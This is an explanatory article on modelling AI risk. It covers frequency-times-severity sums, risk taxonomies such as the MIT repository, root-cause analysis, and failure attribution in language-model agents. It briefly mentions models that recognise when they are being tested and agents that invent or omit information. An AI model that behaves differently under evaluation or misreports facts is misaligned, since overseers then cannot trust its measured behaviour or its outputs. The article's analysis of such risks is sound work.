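# Risk models for AI systems: from root causes and frequencies to harm

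## What a risk model contains

A risk model for an AI system is a structured account of the ways the system could cause harm, with estimates of how often each would happen and how bad it would be. Engineers developed the method for nuclear reactors and aircraft, and banks and insurers have their own versions. People want AI risk models for different purposes. A hospital that buys a narrow AI product may want to know how many mistakes to expect in a year. A government may want to know whether the most capable general-purpose models could help someone build a biological weapon, for which there are almost no past cases to use in estimating a frequency.

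The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define this phrase and that specialists do not agree on what it should mean. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly concludes that risk modelling is a central practice in established high-risk industries but is still at an early stage for the most advanced AI.

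### Two definitions of risk

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that each author define the word in their own way and explain their definition. Recent work on AI draws mainly on two definitions.

The older one comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about the risk of some course of action, they argued, is to ask three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each full answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p*, and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

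R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

On this definition, a risk is a table with one row per scenario. Each row is a category of scenarios ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), and the categories must not overlap, or the analyst would count the same event twice. Kaplan later advised analysts to start by writing down the scenario in which everything goes as planned, which is sensible because every failure is a departure from it.

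The contents of the table depend on what its author knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have seen no risk in reaching for his letters, but anyone who knew about the snake would have. Similarly, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists unequal access to AI systems as a source of uncertainty, because outside researchers often cannot inspect a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour.

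The second, more compact definition comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

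Guide 51 defines harm only as damage to people's health, property or the environment. That is too narrow for AI, which can also damage institutions such as courts or elections, and the AI Act also covers fundamental rights. The word "combination" is imprecise too. It is usually read as multiplication, but neither definition requires that. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that different readings of the word put different systems in the high-risk class.

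### Hazard, harm, risk and capability

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is much smaller in a liner than in a rowboat because the liner is a safeguard. They write this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, which should not be used for calculation but illustrates that adding safeguards reduces a risk without ever bringing it to zero. More exactly, they distinguish a hazard from a risk by removing the likelihoods from the set of triplets, which leaves a list of what could happen and how bad it would be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, instead defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, a definition that fits the crossing better than the ocean.

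A hypothetical example shows how the terms differ. A hospital group uses an AI system to draft 1,000,000 medication instructions a year. Outdated reference data, such as an old dosing table, causes 200 dosing errors a year, and misread units, such as micrograms mistaken for milligrams, cause another 100. Pharmacists check the drafts and catch 95% of the errors. Of the errors that reach patients, 10% cause serious harm.

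The hazard here is a drafting system that can produce a wrong dose, and the harm is an injured patient. The million instructions are the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which errors could occur. The pharmacists' check is a safeguard. The risk pathway, sometimes called a risk scenario, is the chain from the outdated table through a wrong draft and a missed check to an injury. Determining the risk requires knowing all of these.

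A capability is something an AI system can do, together with how well it does it. Developers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks that yield a score. If a benchmark matched the hospital's real work perfectly, the drafting system would score 99.97%, since 300 drafts in a million are wrong. If the pharmacists grew tired and caught 90% of errors instead of 95%, the score would stay the same, but the risk would double, with 30 errors a year reaching patients instead of 15. A clinic that used the same system for 10,000 instructions a year, with pharmacists who catch 95% of errors, would have a hundredth of the hospital's original risk, again with the same score.

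Misuse widens the gap because harm also depends on what an attacker does. A model's skill at finding software flaws does harm only if somebody wants to attack, picks a target and gets through its defences, and a test of the skill covers none of those steps. Jackson and colleagues therefore class capabilities as sources of risk. They consider a benchmark most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or how serious its use would be. Benchmarks are also flawed measures of capability. One score may mix several abilities, and experts at a workshop held by the same researchers worried about models that recognise when they are being tested.

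Benchmark scores are still useful. Touzet and colleagues treat them as inputs to a risk model, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to use them. Specialists assume that a given task is the hardest a model can solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model is to succeed at a given step of an attack. The score then serves as a risk indicator, a measurable quantity from which the modeller infers some other factor, and the inference is explicit, though it can be wrong.

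Company policies have mostly focused on the source of risk. Several leading developers have promised extra protections once a model crosses a capability threshold, and the AI company xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these policies typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer with a capability threshold has said when it will act, but not how much harm it would accept.

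### The basic sum

The simplest way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them for each pathway and add up the results:

Total risk = Σ (frequencyᵢ × severityᵢ)

Frequency is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, here per year, and severity is the size of the harm when an event occurs. Multiplying the two gives an average. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual estimation of AI risk, defines AI risk as this average, the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. If severity is measured in euros, risk is in euros per year, as TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* explains.

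Analysts can rarely observe the frequency of the final harm directly, so they build it up. Murray and colleagues multiply the frequency of the events that start a pathway by the probability that the pathway runs to its end, and then by the harm. For the hospital group, with one serious harm as the unit of severity, the calculation looks like this:

| Pathway | Errors per year | Errors that reach patients (5%) | Serious harms per year (10% of those) |
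|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated reference data | 200 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Misread units | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 1.5 |

The hospital group should expect an average of 1.5 serious harms a year, or about 15 over ten similar years.

The same risk can look alarming or negligible, depending on which event the probability describes. The chance that any one instruction leads to serious harm is 1.5 in a million. At a million instructions a year, the chance of at least one serious harm during the year is about 78%, if the harms occur independently and at a steady rate (1 − e^−1.5). Gasiola and colleagues warn that the AI Act leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies that provide or deploy a system, and that a company could choose the interpretation that suits it. Reporting the frequency together with the exposure, such as 1.5 serious harms per million instructions at a million instructions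 a year, leaves less room for this.

### What the sum leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick called the formula "probability times consequence" misleading. A system that kills one person every year and a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people both have one expected death a year, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick instead keep the whole spread of outcomes as a risk curve. For each level of damage, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The first system's curve starts at certainty for one death and drops to zero for two. The second system's curve stays at 1 in 10,000 from one death to 10,000 deaths.

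Gasiola and colleagues find the same problem in regulation, where a rare but extreme harm could pass as "minimal risk" if judged only by its average. They read the AI Act as putting severity first. The Act bans police use of live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how probable the harm is. The average is a fair summary for the hospital group, because the errors are many and broadly alike, but a government would learn very little from it about the risk of an engineered pandemic.

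The sum also doesn't show how uncertain its inputs are. Suppose the 95% catch rate comes from a small audit, and the true rate could be anywhere from 90% to 98%. The sum could then be anywhere from 3 serious harms a year down to 0.6. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a larger audit would reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick account for it in a second version of their definition, which replaces the single likelihood in each row with a probability distribution over possible frequencies.

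A risk model may also be missing pathways. The hospital table has only two rows, so a third kind of error that no one has noticed yet adds nothing to the 1.5. Kaplan and Garrick propose an extra row for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. The evidence for estimating that probability is that no such scenario has occurred so far. This is some evidence after decades with much the same reactors, but it is much weaker for an AI model that its developer replaces within months.

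Averages can be added across pathways even when the pathways influence each other, but multiplying probabilities along a pathway requires each probability to be conditional on the steps before it. The 95% must therefore be the pharmacists' success rate against these particular errors, which it will not be if they check doses against the same outdated table.

Finally, the 1.5 has no baseline. Doctors and nurses made dosing errors before the hospital group bought the system, and they may have made more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the sum to attacks with AI assistance. For each pathway, it multiplies the volume of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without. The difference between the two results is the uplift, the part of the risk that AI adds.

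### Building pathways and estimating numbers

Risk modelling consists of scenario building and risk estimation. In scenario building, analysts lay out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, usually with tree diagrams, the standard tool. According to Touzet and colleagues, a complete scenario names the hazard and the conditions that must already hold, then puts the intermediate events, including human actions, in causal order. It also marks where a safeguard could succeed or fail, and it ends in a definite harm. In risk estimation, analysts attach a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

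Different people often do the two jobs separately, and Jackson and colleagues think this makes both worse. Without a pathway, analysts tend to estimate whatever they have data on. The hospital group could count its 300 errors precisely and still not know whether they led to 300 injuries or none. A probability also has no clear meaning without a pathway, because "the probability that the check fails" depends on what has reached the check.

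Pathways also need numbers, because without them outdated data and misread units look like equal concerns. With numbers, we can see that outdated data accounts for two thirds of the harm. We can also see that halving the pharmacists' misses, from 5% to 2.5%, would prevent 0.75 serious harms a year, while keeping the reference data current would prevent 1.0. A manager who knows what each measure costs can then choose between them. Numbers also make it easier to tell when a model is wrong. As Murray and colleagues observe, a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise is clearly wrong if the damage stays flat.

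A map of the pathways to harm has some value even without numbers. It can reveal a step that every pathway shares, or two capabilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Numerical estimates are much less useful without such a map, and they can do damage because people give undue weight to figures that look precise. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification, but they warn of this problem and do not claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones.

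This approach may not work for some harms. Murray and colleagues designed their method for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. They do not claim that it works for diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market, which build up through many small changes, so there is no single chain of events to map.

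## Classifying AI risks so that they can be counted

The hospital group's risk table had no row for kinds of error that nobody had noticed. A risk taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for sorting risks or events into them, and it can help find such errors. An analyst can check whether the risk model has a pathway for each category, and can also use the categories as the table's rows and count the events in each.

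A taxonomy with overlapping categories can work well as a checklist but may still be useless for counting, because the same event can be counted twice. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) reviews dozens of AI risk taxonomies and notes that many put comprehensiveness ahead of keeping their categories separate.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues describe a public repository of AI risks, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. It opened in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 documents and reached version 4 in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). It now holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, though some of the project's web pages still give an older count of about 1,600 from 65.

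To build it, the team searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. Of the 17,288 records found, 43 met the criteria, and the team later added 31 more that experts recommended. The team left out classifications for a single sector, so the hospital group would also need a list of medical AI risks.

Each category or subcategory in a source document became an entry, with its original wording kept where possible. Entries can therefore overlap, so there are fewer than 1,725 distinct risks among the 1,725 entries. For example, "privacy risks" can be one entry and the leaking of sensitive information another.

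The team sorted the entries in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy records who or what brings the risk about, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and when the risk occurs. The team could classify 1,480 entries this way:

| Factor | Categories, with share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human (38%), AI (42%), Other (20%) |
| Intent | Intentional (35%), Unintentional (35%), Other (30%) |
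| Timing | Pre-deployment (13%), Post-deployment (62%), Other (25%) |

The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team could place 1,506 entries in it. The names of the subdomains are shortened here:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
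| 2 Privacy and security | 2.1 loss of privacy; 2.2 security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| 3 Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 damage to the information ecosystem | 5% | 47% |
| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 disinformation, surveillance and mass influence; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud and targeted manipulation | 16% | 73% |
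| 5 Human-computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance and unsafe use; 5.2 loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 concentration of power; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 lower value placed on human work; 6.4 competitive dynamics; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 damage to the environment | 19% | 77% |
| 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

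The domain table makes a good checklist because an analyst who starts from a single published framework will probably miss some risks. The median document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covered them all.

Slattery and colleagues kept two taxonomies because they could not fit the documents they reviewed into one. Some documents described how, when or why a risk arises, with little about particular harms. Others listed particular hazards and harms without exploring their causes. Causal categories such as "unintentional" were too broad to be much use alone, and a specific risk such as a privacy leak often did not fit into them.

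An entry has exactly one value for each causal factor, but the domains overlap. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious actors. The coders put each such entry in the single domain they thought most relevant. One person coded each entry, consulting the team where needed, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

### Causes among the effects

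Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) object in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that the two MIT taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause from effect. They say the seventh domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations, could equally be a set of causes. They seem to be right, since a lack of robustness harms nobody until the system makes an error and somebody acts on it. The problem extends to other domains. The sixth, for example, includes competitive dynamics and governance failure, which are conditions under which companies release unsafe systems, but also environmental damage, which is itself a harm.

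Slattery and colleagues describe the domains as covering both hazards and harms, so the mixture is deliberate. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), most taxonomies mix abstract harms with the concrete ways they show up and their causes. For example, a taxonomy may list systematically worse outcomes for a protected group beside the unrepresentative training data that produced them.

Gipiškis and colleagues propose one taxonomy for harms and another for risk sources, their term for anything that can give rise to risk. The term covers hazards as well as root causes. Their harm taxonomy first separates direct harms from side effects. Direct harms come from what an AI system outputs or does, and fall into four groups:

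- system and operational harms, such as failures in critical infrastructure
- content safety harms, such as exposure to violent material
- societal harms, such as deception
- legal and rights-related harms, such as discrimination

The side effects include environmental harm from making and running AI hardware, and inequality if the developers of the best systems become disproportionately powerful.

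The classification uses five dimensions for risk sources. Three of them, entity, intent and stage, closely resemble the MIT factors. The fourth, technical attributes, separates harm that comes from an AI's capabilities, such as designing a bioweapon, from harm that comes from its inadequacies, such as a self-driving car failing to recognise an object. The fifth, failure dynamics, separates isolated failures from failures of a whole system. Counting only faulty components would miss system failures such as the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief stock market collapse in which trading algorithms that were each working as intended interacted and helped to bring prices down.

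Gipiškis and colleagues are right to separate hazards from harms, but their harm taxonomy does not fully maintain the separation. It includes autonomous weapons, which are a hazard. It also lists fraud under societal harms, although fraud is a crime and criminal activities have their own heading. They say that the taxonomy is not meant to be detailed and that completeness matters more than organisation. That is reasonable for a checklist but not for a count, because overlapping categories can lead to the same harm being counted twice.

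*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) keeps more strictly to harms. It groups 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. To refine the categories, the team had volunteers label 39 real incidents and rewrote definitions where the volunteers disagreed.

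### Conditions for counting

A taxonomy's categories must all sit at the same level of the causal chain before anyone can attach frequencies to them. Each year the hospital group has 300 wrong doses, 200 of them caused by outdated data, and 1.5 serious injuries. A table with outdated data, wrong doses and injuries as its categories would total 501.5, because it would count the 200 errors twice and then add the injuries that resulted from wrong doses. The analyst needs separate tables for causes, errors and injuries. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds the same division among incident taxonomies, some of which classify why an incident occurred and others what harm it did. A database can use both kinds if it keeps them in separate fields.

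Categories at the same level can still overlap. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korean cultural risks, criticises an earlier benchmark for separating economic harm from fraud, since both categories cover financial damage. Suppose 80 incidents are labelled "economic harm" and 60 are labelled "fraud", with 50 labelled as both. There are 80 + 60 − 50 = 90 incidents, but adding the two categories gives 140.

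One way to avoid double counting is a written rule that assigns each event to a single category. Another is to allow several labels per event and take the total from the list of incidents, never from the sum of the categories. Abercrombie and colleagues allow several harms per incident, which is sensible because one wrong dose can injure a patient and also lead to a lawsuit against the hospital. Those two losses both count toward the total harm, but a single stolen sum should be counted only once, even if it appears under both "fraud" and "economic harm".

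The taxonomy also needs to state what counts as one event. One outdated dosing table can be counted as one faulty component, 200 wrong drafts, 10 errors that reach patients or one serious injury. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) explicitly counts service incidents and sorts 156 of them into four kinds of root cause: failures of infrastructure, of model configuration, of the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and of operations.

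Whoever defines the unit must also decide whether near misses count. The hospital's pharmacists catch 285 of the 300 wrong drafts each year, so the group can report 300 events if near misses count or 15 if they don't. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that definitions of an AI incident differ on this point. Abercrombie and colleagues ask annotators to mark each harm as actual or potential, which lets later analysts count either way.

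Finally, a taxonomy needs a remainder category for events that fit nowhere else. Without one, coders will drop odd events or force them into the nearest category. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk or marked them as out of scope. Incidents that all three models classified differently went into a separate group. Disagreement like this may only call for a clearer definition, unlike an event that fits no category, which shows a gap in the taxonomy.

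A weakness of the MIT causal taxonomy is that its "Other" category under entity combines risks that arise from humans and AI together with risks that were vaguely described. Readers therefore cannot tell from the category's 20% share how many risks involve an interaction between the two. The domain taxonomy has no category for risks that fit nowhere else. The 219 entries that the team did not place either lacked detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk.

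If the remainder grows, the taxonomy probably needs a new category. But a new category can take events from the old ones, whose frequency will then seem to fall. Designers disagree about how much change to allow. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) makes stability a design goal, while Abercrombie and colleagues consider flexibility essential for new technology. Both, however, expect the top level to stay largely fixed. An analyst who adds categories lower down should reclassify old events before comparing years.

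Whether a taxonomy meets these conditions depends partly on the people using it. Engineers labelled the 156 service incidents using a written rulebook. When they relabelled a sample of 31, about 90% of the labels matched, with a kappa of 0.89 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Causes may be harder to agree on when coders work from public reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children. On a sample of 150, its coders reached acceptable agreement about the kind of harm but only moderate agreement about how the system had failed.

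### A false medical answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe to take, gets a figure that is too high, follows it, and ends up in hospital. This case could fit at least four of Slattery and colleagues' subdomains. False information (3.1) includes misleading statements about medical drugs, overreliance (5.1) includes trusting an AI in a medical emergency, lack of capability (7.3) covers a system that performs its task badly, and toxic content (1.2) includes hazardous advice.

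With 100 such cases a year, one coder could record 100 misinformation events and no system failures, while another recorded the reverse, depending on which domain each considered most relevant. The MIT rule of choosing the most relevant domain does not determine which coder is right. The taxonomy of risk sources also leaves some doubt, since Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that an AI falsehood could count as a capability for fiction or as an inadequacy in telling the truth.

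Agreement between coders alone would not fix this. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a similar problem with invented legal advice and citations, which fitted both the class for model hallucination and the class for legal liability. The author and an engineer from Meta independently chose liability, and they agreed on all 20 incidents in the test. But the hallucination class therefore leaves out hallucinations that led to legal trouble, so its count is too low to use as a frequency of hallucination.

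The case becomes easy to file once each level has its own field:

| Level | Entry for this case |
|---|---|
| Source | The model is unreliable on drug doses |
| Event | A user receives a false medical answer |
| Missing safeguard | The user acts on the answer without checking it |
| Harm | Physical injury |

System failure, misinformation and overreliance are successive steps on one risk pathway, so the coder no longer has to choose between them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) applies a similar approach to 499 reported incidents, using separate codebooks for harms, failure modes and the people affected.

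The fields also show where each number belongs. If a chatbot gives 10,000 false medical answers a year, users act on 5% of them, and 2% of those users are injured, the result is 10 injuries a year. Overreliance is the 5% in this calculation. Giving it a separate row beside the injuries would count the same harm twice, because all 10 injuries already depend on it.

### Why a list gives no ranking

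The percentages in the domain table are shares of what authors have written, so they do not rank risks by how often they occur. AI system failures have 26% of the entries and misinformation 5%, but this does not mean failures are five times as common. An author who splits one concern into ten subcategories adds more entries than an author who states it once, and neither has observed an event. The two columns also differ as measures of how much attention a subject gets, since misinformation has only 5% of the entries but appears in 47% of the documents.

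Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs the repository and refers readers to it for a list of risks, to a separate expert survey for their relative importance, and to an incident tracker for reported harms.

Counting reported events comes closer to measuring frequency, but incident databases rarely include exposure, such as the number of conversations in which an event could have occurred. Suppose one chatbot's false answers injure 40 people in a billion conversations, and another's injure 10 people in ten million. The second chatbot is 25 times as dangerous per conversation, even though it injured a quarter as many people. To rank the two by total harm, an analyst would also need to know how serious the injuries were.

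## What counts as a root cause

In the hospital group's risk table, an outdated dosing table accounts for 200 of the 300 wrong doses a year. This is a claim about what would happen if someone replaced the table: the errors would fall to about 100. A root cause is an underlying condition in the data, model, process or setting whose removal would prevent a failure or make it less frequent. To measure the effect of a condition, an analyst compares the system as it is with the same system without that condition, at the same exposure:

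Effect = frequency with the condition − frequency without it

Here the effect is 300 − 100 = 200 errors a year. The test is counterfactual because the hospital experiences only one of the two situations in a given year. Engineers can sometimes recreate the other, for example by rerunning last year's requests with a current table. Otherwise they have to estimate it.

### Triggers, contributing conditions and failure modes

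Three other things are easy to confuse with a root cause:

| Term | Hospital example | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | The dosing table is outdated | About 200 fewer wrong drafts a year |
| Trigger | A doctor orders a drug whose dose has changed | One fewer wrong draft |
| Contributing condition | One ward orders many such drugs | Fewer wrong drafts, but other wards' orders still go wrong |
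| Failure mode | A draft gives too high a dose | Not a cause: this is the form the failure takes |

A trigger passes the counterfactual test, since without that order there would have been no wrong draft. But it is not a root cause, because it is a single event and the condition behind it remains for the next order. A root cause is harder to distinguish from a contributing condition, because removing either makes failures less frequent. Analysts usually reserve "root cause" for the condition whose removal would largely stop the failures.

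What counts as a root cause also depends on which failure the analyst wants to explain. Pharmacists' fatigue helps explain why wrong doses reach patients, but not why the drafts are wrong.

### The stopping problem

The dosing table may have been outdated because nobody had the job of updating it. Perhaps that was because the hospital group's budget covered buying the system but not maintaining it. Each of these conditions passes the counterfactual test, and an analyst could keep tracing causes back indefinitely.

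How far back to trace a cause depends on who can act on it. An engineer can replace the dosing table, a manager can appoint someone to maintain it, and a regulator can require every hospital to do so. A sensible rule is to keep going back as long as someone using the analysis could change the next condition and doing so would prevent failures that the nearer fix would not. For example, replacing the table removes this year's errors, but appointing someone to maintain it also prevents new ones when doses next change.

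Two analysts with different stopping rules can therefore report different root causes for the same 200 errors without either being wrong. They need to state their stopping rules before anyone compares their counts.

### The AI Hazard Management framework

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for finding root causes while a system is still in development. It calls these root causes "AI hazards", a narrower use of "hazard" than usual. The outdated dosing table would be an AI hazard in this sense, but the drafting system as a whole would not.

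Under one definition, an AI hazard is an underlying cause of a system's inability to maintain its intended functionality. That functionality can include more than accuracy. For example, a tool that screens job applications should also not discriminate by gender.

The framework classifies root causes on three axes:

- **Life-cycle stage** indicates when to act. The stages are scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance.
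- **Mode** indicates how to act. Developers can measure technical causes and often treat them automatically. Socio-technical causes, such as privacy problems, also need human judgement about what to measure. Procedural causes are mistakes in how people develop the system, and other people have to review them.
- **Level** indicates where to act, and so who should do it. The AI developer is mainly responsible for the software. Problems in the wider application, which includes the hardware and the operating environment, need a broader group with domain experts.

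The level axis is a partial answer to the stopping problem, because it connects each cause to people who can change it. The list itself has 24 entries, including these:

| Root cause | Stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate planning of performance requirements | All except data preparation | Procedural | System |
| Discriminative data bias | Data preparation | Socio-technical | System |
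| Insufficient data representation | Data preparation | Technical | System |
| Poor model design choices | Scoping, modelling | Procedural | System |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Technical | System |
| Inappropriate transparency to end users | Scoping, deployment, monitoring | Procedural | Application |
| Data drift (live inputs move away from the training data) | Monitoring | Technical | System |

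Eleven of the framework's 24 root causes are technical, ten are procedural and three are socio-technical. The framework offers no metric for the procedural ones. Some entries also look more like failure modes than root causes. One example is lack of robustness, which means that small changes in a model's input produce large changes in its output. Developers can't remove this directly and have to change an earlier cause, such as the training data.

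The team repeats a three-step process at every stage of the life cycle. To identify root causes, developers and domain experts go through the entries for the current stage, discard those that don't apply, and write down why. To assess the rest, they choose metrics and set acceptance criteria in advance. The criteria depend on the consequences, because a missed diagnosis may matter more than a wrongly rejected job application. For procedural causes, a second person reviews the written reasons for each decision.

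When a cause fails its criterion, the team picks a remedy and measures again. It also rechecks the other criteria, because making a model more robust can make it less accurate overall. The cycle ends when the system meets all the criteria or the team concludes that it can't, in which case the developer receives a warning and has to add other safeguards.

#### The power-grid case

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the process with a neural network that looks for a type of ground fault in power grids. These faults can start wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to detect. The network classifies measurements of voltage and current over time and alerts a human who decides what to do.

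The researchers simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions, four hours in total. They worked through four of the 24 entries:

- **Discriminative data bias.** They ruled this out because the data contained only voltage and current.
- **Lack of robustness.** They judged deliberate attacks extremely unlikely but noisy measurements a real concern. The plan was to test the network on artificially disturbed data, set a maximum acceptable drop in performance, and retrain if the drop was larger.
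- **Transparency.** A dashboard would show the user the input data behind each alert.
- **Data drift.** Grids differ in size and climate, so the team would retrain the network for new locations and regularly compare live data with the training data.

The paper concludes that the case showed the framework's effectiveness, but it reports no measurements: no fault-detection rate before or after, no value for the acceptable drop, and no result from retraining. The case shows that two specialists' knowledge can be turned into a documented plan in an afternoon, which is useful, but not that the plan made failures less frequent. Ruling out discrimination also seems a little hasty, because if the network misses more faults in one region, the people there face a higher wildfire risk, even though the data don't describe people.

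### Root causes in the EU AI Act

A company can also start from what the law requires. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, into 87 obligations. Four raters classified them and found that only 27 directly address a source of risk specific to AI. Another 40 require a process, and 20 require documentation.

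The researchers derived 40 sources of risk from the raters' notes. Seventeen concern data, such as incomplete data or wrong labels. Thirteen concern how people interact with AI, including automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Ten are technical, such as lack of robustness or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

The 13 human-interaction sources extend the search for root causes beyond the model to problems such as systems without a stop function and overseers who lack the necessary skills. Many of these sources are the absence of a safeguard. However, the researchers found that the obligations do not explicitly cover changes in the data after deployment, which the 2023 framework lists as data drift.

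A company should treat the 40 sources as a minimum, because Article 9 requires providers to find all known and foreseeable risks. None of the article's 18 obligations names a specific source. The classification is also least reliable on the most important question, which obligations address AI-specific risks. The four raters agreed least on this question (kappa 0.61), and all of them work in AI at the same institution.

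### Finding the cause when an agent fails

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, running code or issuing a refund. They are useful for studying the causes of failure because the steps leave a record, and researchers can sometimes rerun a failed task with one step changed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a counterfactual definition, under which an error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Several errors in one run can meet this condition, so the researchers choose the earliest. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the first failure from which the run never recovers, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which failure became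 inevitable.

Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it at step 7. The root cause is step 5 under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but step 7 under Chen and colleagues' rule, because the run could still have recovered until then.

| Study | Failed runs | Correct agent found | Correct step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | 54% | 14% |
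| Chen and colleagues | 220 | 66% | 30% |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 | 67–83% on three of four task groups | 36–83%, depending on the task group |

These results are for automated methods, scored against human labels. In Barke and colleagues' study, step accuracy was highest on cloud-service incidents, which had a median of three steps, and lowest on web and file tasks, which had a median of 33.

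Models do better with more information. Chen and colleagues gave them each agent's inputs and the system's configuration as well as the agents' outputs, which raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%. Newer models also do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on Zhang and colleagues' logs. The models found the right step in 43–52% of short logs and 25–39% of long ones. The long-log scores are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used only 28 long logs, and the best model found the right step in about four more of them than the worst.

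#### What went wrong

Barke and colleagues also sorted the decisive failures into nine categories. The shares vary a great deal with the task:

| Category | Retail support (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42) | Web and files (44) | Tasks from earlier datasets (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 21% | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Departed from instructions or plan | 21% | 24% | 18% | 33% |
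| Lacked information about the request | 33% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented or omitted information | 3% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Blocked by safety rules or access limits | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Connection failure | 3% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| No tool for the request | 5% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
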